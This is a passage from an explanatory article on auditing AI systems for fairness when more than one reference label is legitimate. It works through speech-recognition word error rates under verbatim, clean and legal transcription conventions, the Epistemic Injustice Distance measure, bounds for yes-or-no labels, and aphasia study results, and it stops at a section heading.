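# Fairness evaluation when more than one reference label is legitimate

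## Reference labels and what a fairness audit does with them

A fairness audit of an AI system checks whether the system makes more mistakes for some groups of people than for others. To count mistakes, the auditor needs a reference label, or "ground truth", for each input. This is the answer that counts as correct, such as a transcript, a category or a score. For many inputs, competent people working for different purposes would write different labels, so the number of mistakes depends on whose labels the auditor uses.

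Speech transcription offers an example. *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies* (Mei, Choi and colleagues, 2026) discusses a sentence from a speaker with aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain damage. A verbatim transcript reads, "H- he wanted to, they were um, ball, they were having a ball." A transcriber who leaves out the filler and false starts would write, "He wanted to, they were having a ball." A speech therapist tracking a patient's recovery may need the verbatim version. The six people with aphasia whom the researchers asked about transcripts all preferred the cleaned-up version, which they felt came closest to what they had meant to say.

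Suppose a speech recognition system outputs the tidy version. That output has no errors when scored against the tidy transcript, but it is missing five of the thirteen words in the word-for-word transcript.

### The steps of an audit

*Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the usual audit procedure. The inputs were snippets of 5 to 50 seconds from recorded interviews with 73 Black and 42 white speakers in the United States. The team matched the two sets of snippets on length and on the speaker's age and gender, so that these would not explain a difference in results. This left 2,141 snippets per group. The system outputs were transcripts from five commercial products, made by Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft, and the reference labels were transcripts by human experts. The team measured the error of each machine transcript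 against the human one and averaged the errors for each group. The average was 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers.

That last figure is the fairness gap, which is the difference in error rate between two groups when both are measured against the same reference. It was 12 points for Microsoft's system, the most accurate of the five, and 22 points for Apple's, the least accurate.

The error measure in this audit was the word error rate (WER), the standard one for speech recognition:

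WER = (S + D + I) / N

Here S is the number of words the system replaced, D the number it left out, I the number it added, and N the number of words in the reference transcript. If the reference is "he fed the cat" and the system outputs "he fed a cat", there is one substitution in four words, so the WER is 25%. The tidy output above leaves out five of the 13 words in the word-for-word transcript, so its WER against that transcript is 5/13, or 38%. A system that wrote down every sound would do worse if it were scored against the tidy transcript. The same five words would count as insertions, and the reference has only eight words, so the WER would be 5/8, or 63%. Because insertions raise the number of errors without raising N, the WER can exceed 100%.

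McNamara, del Río Fernández and colleagues (2024) point out in *Style-agnostic evaluation of ASR using multiple reference transcripts* that WER depends on an exact match between words. It also gives every mismatch the same weight, so a missing "um" raises the score as much as a wrong name. A difference in transcription style that a reader might hardly notice can therefore change the score substantially.

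Auditors try to remove trivial mismatches before they compare the two texts. They usually convert both to lower case and delete the punctuation, and many also treat "gonna" and "going to" as the same or strip out fillers. Mei and colleagues observe that audit studies rarely define this cleaning step, although it can decide the result. The systems' defaults also vary. When the team collected its transcripts in October 2023, Amazon's service kept fillers and broken-off words, while most of its competitors dropped at least the broken-off words. A cleaning script therefore contains a labeling convention, meaning a systematic rule for turning an input into a reference label, such as "write down every um" or "leave out repeated words". Whoever wrote the script may not have thought of this rule as a choice about correctness.

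When averaging, an auditor can either pool all of a group's words as if they came from one long recording or compute a WER for each recording and average those. Mei and colleagues did both. The second method gave error rates 4 to 9 points higher but had much less effect on the gap between speakers with and without aphasia, which stayed between 6 and 12 points either way.

Finally, the auditor has to decide whether the gap is large enough to matter. According to *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026), the standard practice is to compute a single number and compare it with a fixed threshold. Ferrara objects that in small groups this number can be mostly noise, and proposes statistical tests that account for group size. These tests address uncertainty from small samples but not uncertainty about the reference labels, because a larger sample scored against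 the same labels still depends on the convention used to produce them.

Many systems return a yes or a no instead of text: this post is offensive, this defendant is likely to reoffend. Auditors of such systems rely on two rates:

- The false positive rate is the share of inputs with the reference label "no" to which the system answers "yes".
- The true positive rate is the share of inputs with the reference label "yes" to which the system answers "yes".

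A filter that flags 2 of 20 harmless posts and 9 of 10 offensive ones has a false positive rate of 10% and a true positive rate of 90%. If reviewers with a different guideline label one of the nine flagged offensive posts harmless, the filter's decisions are the same, but its false positive rate rises to 3 in 21, about 14%, and its true positive rate falls to 8 in 9, about 89%. If such posts come mostly from one group, the gap in these rates between groups also changes.

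A common fairness criterion, equalized odds, requires both rates to be equal across groups. Another, statistical parity, requires only that the system answer "yes" equally often for each group. An auditor can check statistical parity without reference labels, so a dispute about labels does not affect the result. However, statistical parity does not distinguish correct "yes" answers from mistaken ones.

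### Why two labels of one input can differ

A disagreement between two labels may have four quite different causes, and they call for different responses.

The simplest is a slip. A labeler is tired or distracted and marks a true statement as false, though the same person would have marked it correctly an hour earlier. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, place slips inside a small statistical model of labeling:

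label = μ + β + ρ + σ

In this sum, μ is the true label of the item and the other three terms are errors. β is the difficulty of the item, ρ is the lasting tendencies of the labeler, and σ is whatever affected the labeler at that moment. A slip is part of σ, and asking several people, or the same person twice, will usually expose it.

A second cause is annotator disagreement, in which attentive people with the same instructions still give different labels. Sometimes the item is ambiguous, as in Chew and colleagues' example "There is a bird in a cage that can talk", where either the bird or the cage might be the one that talks. Sometimes the labelers differ, as when only one has medical training. On subjects such as hate speech, both labelers may be right by their own standards. For those tasks, Chew and colleagues extend the model so that each labeler can have a separate true answer.

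Labels can also differ because the labelers followed different conventions. The transcription company Rev, for example, offers verbatim transcripts, which keep fillers, stutters and repetitions, and non-verbatim transcripts, which are lightly edited for readability. *Quantification of stylistic differences in human- and ASR-produced transcripts* (Heuser et al., 2024) treats both as valid styles and warns that comparing them directly would show several "errors" even when humans made both transcripts.

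In *Transcription Policy as a Latent Variable*, Wagner, Zusag and Thallinger (2026) compared verbatim and cleaned reference transcripts of the same audio, with the same content words. The WER between the two was 3.7% on TED-LIUM, a collection of recorded talks, and 12.1% on AMI, a collection of recorded meetings. Neither benchmark's own transcripts quite follow a standard style. TED-LIUM's, for example, include repetitions but omit fillers and cut-off words.

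Adding more labelers will not remove a difference of this kind. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) has an example that shows why, although the paper uses it for a broader point. If you measure a person's height many times with an unbiased ruler, the average approaches the true value. But no number of measurements will settle whether shoes should count, or whether sitting height is the relevant quantity for someone who uses a wheelchair, because those are questions about what to measure. In the model above, a new convention replaces μ itself, while repeated labeling can only reduce the errors around it.

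The last cause is a label that poorly represents what the auditor meant to measure. The standard example is COMPAS, a tool that American courts have used to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending. As Buyl and De Bie (2022) recall in *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness*, critics attacked it for having a higher false positive rate for Black defendants than for white ones, meaning that it wrongly predicted a high risk for Black defendants more often. But these errors were identified from records of new arrests, and an arrest is not the same as a crime. Where the police patrol one group more heavily, that group will have more arrests for the same behavior. Buyl and De Bie conclude that without an unbiased record of who reoffended, nobody can properly measure the tool's fairness this way.

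*Fairness On The Ground* (Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar case in medicine. An algorithm predicted patients' future costs as a proxy for their need for care. Black patients tended to incur lower costs than white patients with the same need, so the algorithm underestimated their need. An auditor who finds a bad proxy should look for a better label, but verbatim and non-verbatim transcripts may not need replacing, because each suits its own purpose.

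Differing conventions create the difficulty with several legitimate references, and the other three causes matter mainly because they are easy to confuse with this one. Here, a convention is legitimate if professionals recognize it, it serves a real purpose, and nobody designed it to raise or lower a particular system's score. This definition condenses the tests that Choi, Teleki and colleagues (2026) propose in *Beyond Single Ground Truth*. An input's legitimate reference set contains every label that at least one legitimate convention would give it. The enforced reference is the label from the one convention that the audit scores against.

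Real cases can have more than one of these causes. Bakalar and colleagues, who worked on fairness at Facebook, found it useful to ask separately whether human labelers apply the company's policy correctly and whether the policy itself is fair. If labelers correctly apply an unfair policy, an audit that takes the policy for granted will accurately report no labeling error, but it won't detect that the policy is unfair.

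### Where the idea came from

Linguists were debating transcription well before anyone audited speech recognition for fairness. *The politics of transcription* (Bucholtz, 2000) separates what a transcriber chooses to include from how they write it. Bucholtz divides ways of writing it into a "naturalized" style, which follows the conventions of written prose, and a "denaturalized" style, which keeps the features of speech. These correspond roughly to today's non-verbatim and verbatim transcripts.

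The main example is a police interrogation in California in 1995, after which a man went to prison for life under the state's three-strikes law. The public defender asked Bucholtz to examine the tape, and she disagreed with the police transcript at several points. In the police transcript, the officer told the suspect that he would not "make you deal with anybody". Bucholtz heard "make a deal with anybody", which suggests bargaining over a confession. The police transcript also had the suspect saying "you got to understand" but the officer saying the more standard "you've got to understand".

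These are two different problems. The officer said one thing or the other about a deal, so at least one transcript is mistaken. Whether to tidy up grammar is a matter of convention, and the problem there is that the transcriber did it for one man and not the other. For fairness evaluation, it is enough that more than one set of transcription rules is acceptable and that the rules affect groups differently. Bucholtz goes further, concluding that "all transcripts take sides" and that an objective transcription is impossible, and applies this to the academic transcript as well as the police one.

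A separate line of work studies disagreement among labelers. Chew and colleagues trace it back to a 1979 method by Dawid and Skene, which estimates the true label and each labeler's reliability together, and so treats disagreement as error. Later authors, including Aroyo and Welty (2015) and Plank (2022), argued that disagreement on subjective tasks is often information worth keeping. Most of this research concerns people who share one set of instructions, but its central concern, that a single label can hide a reasonable difference of view, also applies beyond that case.

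Jacobs and Wallach brought the language of measurement to fairness research. They distinguish a construct, such as socioeconomic status or the risk of reoffending, from its operationalization, the procedure that produces a number for it. They argue that many harms people attribute to algorithms arise from a mismatch between the two. They also separate disputes about how best to measure an agreed idea from disputes about what the idea means, which are disputes about values. Disagreements over transcripts can be of either kind. Two linguists may agree that a transcript should record every sound but disagree on how to spell a hesitation, while a therapist and a newspaper editor may want different things from a transcript.

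In May 2026, Choi and colleagues combined these strands in a critique of what they call reference monism, the practice of scoring against one convention as if it were the only correct one. They point out that fairness criteria such as equalized odds take the reference label as given, so an auditor who uses them cannot detect a disparity that comes from the choice of reference. Their remedy includes Epistemic Injustice Distance (EID), a measure of a group's extra error under the enforced convention.

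Researchers in machine translation have long scored systems against several human translations, and McNamara et al. and Heuser et al. both showed in 2024 that transcription style affects speech recognition scores. The newer claim is that when an audit enforces one convention, the added error may be larger for some groups of speakers than for others.

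## How one enforced reference turns a difference of practice into error

A speech recognition system can get every word right and still score worse for one speaker than for another. This happens when the system and the reference follow different conventions, and one speaker uses more of the words on which those conventions differ.

### A worked example

Suppose two speakers ask for the same thing. Speaker A says "I um I want the the blue cup" (eight words), and Speaker B says "um I want the blue cup" (six words). A transcriber who leaves out fillers and repetitions would write "I want the blue cup" (five words) for both.

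A system that writes down every word produces output identical to the verbatim references, so its WER against them is 0% for both speakers. Against the clean references, Speaker A's "um" and the extra "I" and "the" count as three insertions in a five-word reference, which gives a WER of 60%. Speaker B's single "um" gives 20%. An auditor who had only the clean references would report a fairness gap of 40 percentage points, although the system made no recognition errors.

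A system that outputs clean text, by contrast, has a 0% error rate for both speakers against the clean references, but against the verbatim references it leaves out three of Speaker A's eight words and one of Speaker B's six.

| Output | Reference | Speaker A | Speaker B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim | Verbatim | 0/8 = 0% | 0/6 = 0% | 0 points |
| Verbatim | Clean | 3/5 = 60% | 1/5 = 20% | 40 points |
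| Clean | Clean | 0/5 = 0% | 0/5 = 0% | 0 points |
| Clean | Verbatim | 3/8 = 37.5% | 1/6 = 16.7% | 20.8 points |

The gap in the last row is smaller because the verbatim references are longer. If a speaker adds k fillers and repetitions to n other words, the mismatch adds k/n to the WER against a clean reference but only k/(n + k) against a verbatim one. When k equals n, a flawless verbatim transcript has a WER of 100% against the clean reference, while a flawless clean transcript has a WER of 50% against the verbatim one.

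Real systems show the same crossover. McNamara and colleagues tested two output modes of Rev's speech recognition service on 16 hours of podcasts. The verbatim mode had a WER of 8.0% against verbatim references and 12.3% against non-verbatim ones. For the non-verbatim mode, the figures were 12.5% and 7.1%.

In the example, a script that deleted every "um" and every repeated word from both texts would remove the mismatch. Real recordings are harder to clean. On the same podcasts, OpenAI's speech recognition service had a WER of 11.2% against the verbatim references. McNamara and colleagues deleted fillers, standardized spellings and numbers, and then removed stutters, repeated words and phrases such as "you know". These steps lowered the WER only to 9.2%. When they let the output match either human transcript wherever the two differed, it fell to 5.5%. The rules had missed, for example, repetitions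 of three or more words and places where the human transcriber wrote down overlapping speech that the system skipped.

Another way to check whether a system has lost anything important is to measure its content loss rate, which Wagner and colleagues use. This rate ignores extra words and gives the share of words in the clean reference that are missing from the output. In the example it is zero for both speakers and both systems. When they tested Whisper, OpenAI's openly available speech recognition model, on the TED-LIUM talks, its WER was 5.7% or 7.3% depending on the reference, but its content loss was 3.8% either way. They attribute the rest of the WER to style, but it can also include words the system made up, because an invented word adds an insertion without removing anything from the clean reference.

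### Formulas for the cost of one reference

Choi and colleagues turn the comparison into a measure. Let x be a recording, h(x) the system's output for it, and P a set of legitimate conventions. If r(x, p) is the transcript that convention p gives, the legitimate reference set is

R(x; P) = { r(x, p) : p in P }

An audit enforces one of these conventions; call it e. The Epistemic Injustice Distance for a group g is then

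EID(g) = average over x in g of [ WER(h(x), r(x, e)) − min over p in P of WER(h(x), r(x, p)) ]

In words, you score each output against the enforced reference and against whichever legitimate reference suits it best, subtract the second score from the first, and average the differences over the group's recordings. The result cannot be negative, because the enforced reference is itself in the set. The comparison between groups is

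ΔEID(g, g′) = EID(g) − EID(g′)

When the verbatim system is scored against clean references, EID is 60 points for Speaker A and 20 for Speaker B, so ΔEID is 40. When the clean system is scored against the same references, both EIDs are zero. If the audit enforced verbatim references instead, the clean system would have EIDs of 37.5 and 16.7 points and a ΔEID of 20.8. Each speaker's words are the same in every comparison, so neither EID nor ΔEID describes the speakers alone. Choi and colleagues interpret a positive ΔEID as a sign of injustice, but that interpretation needs a moral argument as well as the arithmetic.

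They also define a "hermeneutical gap", where "hermeneutical" means "to do with interpretation". This is the distance between the enforced convention and the convention c that best represents a group's own norms:

H(g, e) = average over x in g of WER(r(x, e), r(x, c))

This formula compares two references and does not use the system's output. However, the paper is unclear about which reference's word count is the denominator. In the paper's usual notation it is the second transcript's, but in the accompanying text it is the enforced reference's. If verbatim transcription best represents both speakers and the audit enforces clean references, the distances are 37.5% and 16.7% using the formula as written, but 60% and 20% using the definition in the text. Anyone who reports a hermeneutical gap should therefore state the denominator.

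Choi and colleagues compared the references indirectly, by first aligning each one with a system's output. The measured distance between verbatim and non-verbatim transcripts ranged from 6.8% to 10.9%, depending on the system. The distance between two fixed texts should not depend on a third, and an auditor can avoid this problem by comparing the references directly.

### How much of a gap comes from the reference

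The definition of EID allows an auditor to split a fairness gap into two parts. For each group,

WER on the enforced reference = WER on the most favourable reference + EID

Subtracting one group's equation from the other's gives

measured gap = gap on the most favourable references + ΔEID

Both parts of the gap appear if the verbatim system mishears Speaker A's "cup" as "cap". Speaker A's WER is then 1/8, or 12.5%, against the verbatim reference and 4/5, or 80%, against the clean one. Speaker B's scores are still 0% and 20%. With clean references enforced, the measured gap is 60 points. Of these, 12.5 remain when each speaker is scored against the most favourable reference, and the other 47.5 are ΔEID. In Choi and colleagues' figures for one system, the gap of 21.7 points between speakers with non-fluent aphasia and control speakers splits in the same way into 13.5 and 8.2 points.

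Convention does not account for all of ΔEID, however. In the example, fillers and repetitions account for 40 of the 47.5 points. The other 7.5 come from the misheard word, which is one error in five words instead of one in eight. A shorter reference increases the weight of every real mistake, and EID includes that increase.

The gap measured on each group's most favourable reference may not match the result of any audit that applies one convention to both groups. One group's most favourable reference might be a verbatim transcript and the other's a legal transcript, which keeps hedges such as "I think" but tidies up slips of the tongue.

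Finally, ΔEID can be negative even when the measured gap is large. As Choi and colleagues note, an empty output has a WER of 100% against every reference, so its EID is zero. Suppose the verbatim system outputs nothing for Speaker A and works normally for Speaker B. With clean references enforced, the measured gap is 100 − 20 = 80 points. On the most favourable references it is 100 points, so ΔEID is −20. Someone who saw only the −20 might think Speaker B was worse off, so an auditor should report ΔEID together with the gap on the most favourable references.

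### Yes-or-no labels

When the labels are yes or no, an auditor can limit the effect of the reference without knowing anything about the system. Suppose two legitimate guidelines for offensive posts disagree on a share d of a group's posts. Switching from one guideline to the other changes nothing for the remaining posts. On each disputed post, the system's answer matches exactly one of the guidelines, so the switch turns either a correct answer into an error or an error into a correct answer. The group's error rate can therefore move by at most d, and the gap between groups A and B by at most the sum of their shares:

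change in gap ≤ d(A) + d(B)

For example, suppose each group has 100 posts, and the guidelines disagree on ten of group A's and four of group B's. Under the enforced guideline, the system makes 18 errors for group A and six for group B, a gap of 12 points. In the extreme case, those errors include all ten of group A's disputed posts and none of group B's. Under the other guideline, group A would then have eight errors and group B ten, so the gap would move by 14 points and change direction. Switching between these guidelines could not have closed a gap of 20 points.

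This limit holds whatever causes the disagreement, including mistakes. *Quantifying and mitigating the impact of label errors on model disparity metrics* (2023) cites an analysis that found that 30% of 1,000 items sampled from Google's dataset of emotion labels were mislabeled. With d that high, the limit would be too loose to be very useful, though correcting the mistakes would tighten it.

The limit applies to the overall error rate but not to the false positive rate or the true positive rate, because switching guidelines also changes the denominators of those two rates. If 20 of 100 posts are labeled "no" and a filter flags ten of those 20, its false positive rate is 50%. If another guideline changes ten of the 20 labels to "yes", it relabels only a tenth of the posts but could move the rate by 50 points, down to 0% if the filter flagged all ten or up to 100% if it flagged none of them.

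Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, derive exact limits for this kind of relabeling. Let n be the share of a group's items with the label "no", and f the share that are false positives. If a small share a of the items changes from "no" to "yes", the new false positive rate lies between

(f − a) / (n − a) and f / (n − a)

They apply such limits to COMPAS, whose arrest-based labels miss people who reoffended without being caught. To keep the analysis simple, they assume the records for Black defendants are complete. If an extra 12% of white defendants had reoffended without an arrest, the two groups would have the same reoffending rate. Even then, most ways of dividing these people between high and low predicted risk would widen the gaps in error rates. For some amounts of hidden reoffending, a gap could also change direction.

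### The choice of references to include

EID depends on which references an auditor considers legitimate. Adding a reference never raises the minimum error across references, as McNamara and colleagues point out for WER, so it can only raise EID or leave it unchanged.

Suppose a system drops fillers but keeps repetitions, and outputs "I I want the the blue cup" for Speaker A. Its WER is 40% against the clean reference and 12.5% against the verbatim one, so EID is 27.5 points when the clean reference is enforced. The auditor then adds a third convention that, like the system, keeps repetitions and omits fillers, much as TED-LIUM's transcripts do. The output matches this new reference perfectly, and EID rises to 40 points although neither the system nor the enforced reference has changed. Two EIDs are therefore comparable only if they use the same list of conventions. Adding a convention may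 raise or lower ΔEID, because the new reference may help either group more.

A system can also match a reference for the wrong reason, even if nobody designed the reference to suit it. *False Confidence* (2026) describes an audit of software that outlines structures in MRI scans of the neck. Experts made some of the reference labels, and a model trained on those labels made the rest. When a new model was trained on the same expert labels, its outlines were closer to the automated labels than to the expert ones. Scoring it against the automated labels raised its Dice score, a measure of overlap, by about 8 points. If an auditor included automated labels among the legitimate references, the minimum would often come from them, and EID would treat this resemblance as a penalty from enforcing the experts' labels.

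The rule about adding references also assumes that the software finds the true minimum. In one of McNamara and colleagues' tests, the model Canary-1B had a WER of 15.7% against the combined references, worse than against either reference alone. The alignment program takes shortcuts to save time, and it had gone wrong on a file where the model's output contained a long stretch of made-up text. Without that file, the WER was 6.7%.

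### One best reference per recording or per group

By definition, EID uses the most favourable reference for each recording. Choi and colleagues instead calculate it by averaging each group's WER under each convention and picking the lowest average. If the averages weight every recording equally, the definition always gives an EID at least as large as the calculation does, because choosing a reference separately for each recording can lower the minimum WER but never raise it.

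The difference can be considerable when a system is inconsistent. Suppose Speaker A says the sentence about the cup twice, and the system writes it verbatim the first time and clean the second:

| | First recording | Second recording | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| WER on the clean reference | 60% | 0% | 30% |
| WER on the verbatim reference | 0% | 37.5% | 18.75% |
| Lower of the two | 0% | 0% | 0% |

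With clean references enforced, the calculation gives an EID of 30 − 18.75 = 11.25 points, while the definition gives 30. This kind of inconsistency is common in practice. Wagner and colleagues trained versions of Whisper on mixtures of verbatim and clean transcripts, without marking which was which. When 15% to 85% of the mixture was verbatim, the models transcribed some disfluencies and omitted others.

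EID as defined may therefore be positive even when the published figure is zero. A non-verbatim system usually scores best on average against non-verbatim references, so the group calculation gives zero when an audit enforces them. Under the definition, each recording in which the system transcribed an "um" could still add to the total. Each group's calculated EID is a lower limit on its defined EID, but a calculated ΔEID may be too high or too low because it is the difference between two lower limits.

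Choosing a reference for each recording can make random answers look like adherence to another guideline. This is easiest to see with yes-or-no labels, where any answer matches one of two guidelines that disagree. A system that tossed a coin on every disputed post would disagree with the enforced guideline on about half of them, and the definition would attribute all of those disagreements to enforcement. Its EID would be d/2 even though it follows neither guideline. The group calculation gives roughly zero because the coin matches both guidelines equally often. The group calculation is therefore better at detecting a system that consistently follows another convention, though it can miss the effect of enforcement when different conventions suit different recordings within a group.

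### Noise in the minimum

Noise in the estimated error rates can also bias the group calculation. *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value* (Van Hasselt, 2013) proves that the highest of several unbiased estimates is, on average, at least as high as the true maximum. By the same reasoning, the lowest of several estimated error rates tends to be too low. The paper cites an experiment in which a classifier's true error rate was 50%, but the lowest estimate across its settings was 41.7%. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) contains a similar proof about reporting the best of several noisy skill estimates. Because EID subtracts a minimum, noise tends to make it too high.

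For M estimates, the bias is at most

√( (M − 1)/M × sum of the estimates' variances )

With three conventions and a standard error of 2 points for each WER, the limit on the bias is 2.8 points. A smaller group might have a standard error of 4 points, which raises the limit to 5.7. So a small group can appear to have a higher EID than a large one when their true EIDs are equal. The real bias will often be well below these limits. The three scores tend to rise and fall together because they come from the same recordings and outputs, and if one convention is clearly the most favourable, noise will rarely change which one has the lowest WER.

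Choi and colleagues had 12 speakers with non-fluent aphasia and 29 control speakers. They suggest that future work use bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data. Bootstrapping alone may not be enough, because Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, found that common summaries of the disparity among many groups are also too high on average, especially when some groups are small. Resampling adds to the noise already in the data, so ordinary bootstrap intervals miss the true disparity much more often than they should. After the team corrected for both sources of noise, disparities in a real income dataset that had looked statistically significant no longer did. Their correction is for the variance between groups, so an auditor could not apply it directly to a minimum over references.

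A simpler check is to choose the most favourable convention using half of a group's speakers and compute the WER on the other half. Van Hasselt proves that any bias in such methods, known as cross-validation, is in the opposite direction. In the experiment with the 50% error rate, cross-validation gave 54.2%. An auditor who computes EID both ways will get one figure that tends to be too high and one that tends to be too low.

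Choosing a reference for each recording avoids this sampling bias, because the auditor then takes the minimum for each recording before averaging. But it makes EID sensitive to transcribers' slips. Suppose a fluent speaker says "I want the blue cup". Every convention gives the same transcript, so EID should be zero. If the transcriber of the enforced reference types "cap", a correct output has a WER of 20% against that reference and 0% against the others, and EID is 20 points. If the slip is in one of the other references, EID stays at zero. In such cases slips can raise EID but never lower it, so they do not cancel out over many recordings.

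Transcribers can differ considerably even when they follow the same rules. *Quantification of stylistic differences in human- and ASR-produced transcripts* reports that two verbatim transcripts of the same interviews differed by about 10% WER, although Heuser and colleagues ordered both from Rev and both followed the same style guide. To find out how much of an EID comes from such differences, an auditor could order a second transcript under the enforced convention and calculate EID using only the two transcripts that follow it.

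### More disfluent speech and larger differences

ΔEID will usually favour the more fluent group even without noise. For a flawless verbatim system scored against clean references, a speaker's EID is k/n, the number of fillers and repetitions divided by the number of other words. ΔEID is then the difference between two such ratios.

In the worked example, every filler or repetition counts as one error, whoever says it. ΔEID is 40 points because Speaker A says three and Speaker B says one. A positive ΔEID does not mean that the audit penalizes an "um" more heavily from one speaker than from another.

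An auditor could check for that kind of unequal treatment by dividing each group's extra errors by its number of fillers, repetitions and false starts. Here the ratio is one for both speakers. It would be higher for Speaker A if, for example, a system reliably removed short fillers but left in the longer false starts that are more common in Speaker A's speech. Even when the ratios are equal, the total numbers of extra errors can be very unequal, and whether that is unfair is a separate question.

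Choi and colleagues expect the hermeneutical gap to predict the size of EID for systems trained mainly on majority speech. Part of that relationship is arithmetic, because a system that reproduces a group's preferred transcripts exactly has an EID equal to the hermeneutical gap, as long as the denominator comes from the enforced transcript.

### What a perfect system would score

A system that outputs exactly what the enforced convention requires will have a WER of 0%, however far that convention is from the others. In the worked example, the clean system scores 0% for Speaker A against the enforced clean reference, even though the two references are three words apart. This contradicts an appendix in which Choi and colleagues write that when an audit uses a misaligned reference, even a "perfect" system cannot score below the distance between conventions, which they call an irreducible penalty.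 In the main text, however, they allow for this result, writing that a system tuned to a group and to the enforced convention could have a low EID despite a large hermeneutical gap.

The claim is correct if "perfect" means following the group's own convention without error. The system's output is then identical to the group's preferred transcript, so its WER on the enforced reference equals the distance between that transcript and the reference.

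A weaker statement holds for every system. Its errors against the two references must add up to at least the number of edits needed to change one reference directly into the other, because changing the first into the system's output and then the output into the second can't take fewer edits. For Speaker A that number is three, so no system can make zero errors against both references. The verbatim system makes three errors against the clean reference and none against the verbatim one, the clean system makes none and three, and the system that drops only fillers makes two and one.

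It also follows that switching references can change the number of errors by at most the number of edits between the references. This is the transcript version of the limit on yes-or-no labels. The limit always holds for error counts, but not always for error rates. When the verbatim system misheard "cup" as "cap", Speaker A's EID was 67.5 points, more than the 60% distance between the references, because the misheard word raised the error rate more against the shorter reference. An auditor using this limit should apply it to the counts before dividing by the length of the reference.

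## Measurements from speech transcription

The most complete measurement of how a reference can change a fairness gap comes from a study of speech by people with aphasia. Choi and colleagues used 8 hours and 58 minutes of interviews from AphasiaBank, a research collection, with 29 control speakers and 30 speakers with aphasia. Eighteen of the speakers with aphasia had the fluent type, in which people speak at a normal pace but often use the wrong word. The other 12 had non-fluent aphasia and spoke slowly, in short phrases.

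Rev's transcribers wrote a verbatim, a non-verbatim (or "clean") and a legal reference for every recording. The team then scored seven system configurations against all three. Five were Rev's own: version 2 in verbatim and non-verbatim mode, and version 3 in verbatim, non-verbatim and legal mode. The other two were Whisper and CrisperWhisper, a variant of Whisper tuned to keep disfluencies.

### Speakers with aphasia

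The same output from Rev's version 2 in verbatim mode had a WER of 9.81% against the verbatim references, 10.46% against the legal ones and 17.38% against the clean ones. As in the worked example, insertions account for the increase, rising from 2.18% on the verbatim references to 12.26% on the clean ones, while deletions and substitutions both fell slightly.

Switching from verbatim to clean references raised WER more for people with aphasia than for control speakers. WER rose from 4.03% to 8.76% for control speakers and from 17.53% to 30.44% for speakers with non-fluent aphasia, so the gap between these two groups grew from 13.50 to 21.68 points. EID is the extra error compared with the most favourable reference. With clean references enforced, it was 4.73 points for control speakers, 12.91 for speakers with non-fluent aphasia and 12.14 for speakers with fluent aphasia. ΔEID between the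 control and non-fluent groups was therefore 8.18 points.

Choi and colleagues describe this as a 60% increase in the fairness gap, which is correct if the gap is measured in percentage points. But the ratio between the groups' error rates fell. Speakers with non-fluent aphasia had 4.3 times the control group's error rate on the verbatim references and 3.5 times on the clean ones, so an auditor who reports ratios would conclude that the clean references made the disparity smaller.

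The results for Rev's other modes also complicate the argument against clean references. This table gives the gap between speakers with non-fluent aphasia and control speakers, in percentage points, and the ΔEID when an audit enforces clean references:

| Rev system | Verbatim reference | Clean reference | Legal reference | ΔEID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v2 verbatim | 13.50 | 21.68 | 13.89 | 8.18 |
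| v2 non-verbatim | 19.84 | 10.72 | 11.27 | 0.00 |
| v3 verbatim | 16.75 | 20.75 | 17.13 | 4.00 |
| v3 non-verbatim | 23.60 | 13.84 | 16.74 | 0.00 |
| v3 legal | 21.93 | 15.26 | 14.45 | −1.37 |

For the two systems that output clean text, the clean reference gives the smallest gap. Version 3 in non-verbatim mode has a gap of 13.84 points on the clean references and 23.60 on the verbatim ones. Enforcing verbatim references would give a ΔEID of 9.12 points for version 2 and 9.76 for version 3, more than clean references add for any system. Clean references widened the gap only for systems that transcribe disfluencies.

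Whisper does not seem to be one of those systems. It had its lowest WER, 19.19%, on the clean references and its highest, 23.85%, on the verbatim ones. CrisperWhisper did best on the legal references, at 26.20%, and had a WER of 29.67% on the verbatim ones despite its special training. Choi and colleagues break results down by speaker group only for the Rev systems, so their study does not show how clean references affect the gap for Whisper.

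People with non-fluent aphasia got considerably worse transcripts with every system and reference convention in the table. The smallest gap is 10.72 points.

### Which reference is most favourable

In Choi and colleagues' detailed results, verbatim references were the most favourable for speakers with non-fluent aphasia only when the system was in verbatim mode. With the non-verbatim systems, the clean reference was the most favourable for all three groups, and with the legal-mode system, the legal reference was. These results do not support the paper's statement that speakers with non-fluent aphasia consistently benefit from verbatim conventions.

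The five systems and three speaker groups give 15 combinations, and in 13 of them the most favourable reference matched the system's output mode. Both exceptions involve speakers with fluent aphasia, for whom the verbatim systems scored slightly better on the legal references, by 1.03 points for version 2 and 0.13 for version 3. EID in this study therefore depends mostly on the output mode selected in the software, and the speaker's group affects how much a mismatch worsens the score.

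The negative ΔEID for the legal-mode system should be read with particular caution. Choi and colleagues attribute it to the verbatim reference remaining the best one for speakers with non-fluent aphasia, but the system's WER for those speakers was about 10 points higher on the verbatim references than on the legal ones. The sign is also in doubt. The published EIDs imply a gap of 13.08 points on the clean references, but the paper's table of gaps lists 15.26. If 15.26 is correct, ΔEID is +0.81.

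Neither value would mean much in a sample this small. The paper gives no confidence intervals, but in one comparison it reports a mean distance of 7.4% between verbatim and clean transcripts, with a standard deviation of 8.1 points. If EID varies about that much from speaker to speaker, the difference between a group of 12 and a group of 29 has a standard error of roughly 2.8 points. By that estimate, chance is an unlikely explanation for a ΔEID of 8.18, but could easily produce the 4.00 for version 3 in verbatim mode.

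Rev also had a large part in the study. Its transcribers wrote the references following its guidelines, one author works there, and the lead author did some of the work during an internship there. This matters most when comparing Rev with Whisper. *Quantification of stylistic differences in human- and ASR-produced transcripts* notes that Rev trained its speech recognition on transcripts by the same population of transcribers. Rev's systems therefore have an advantage on Rev's references that is unrelated to how accurately they recognize words. This problem affects comparisons between two modes of the same Rev system less.

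### Speakers who stutter

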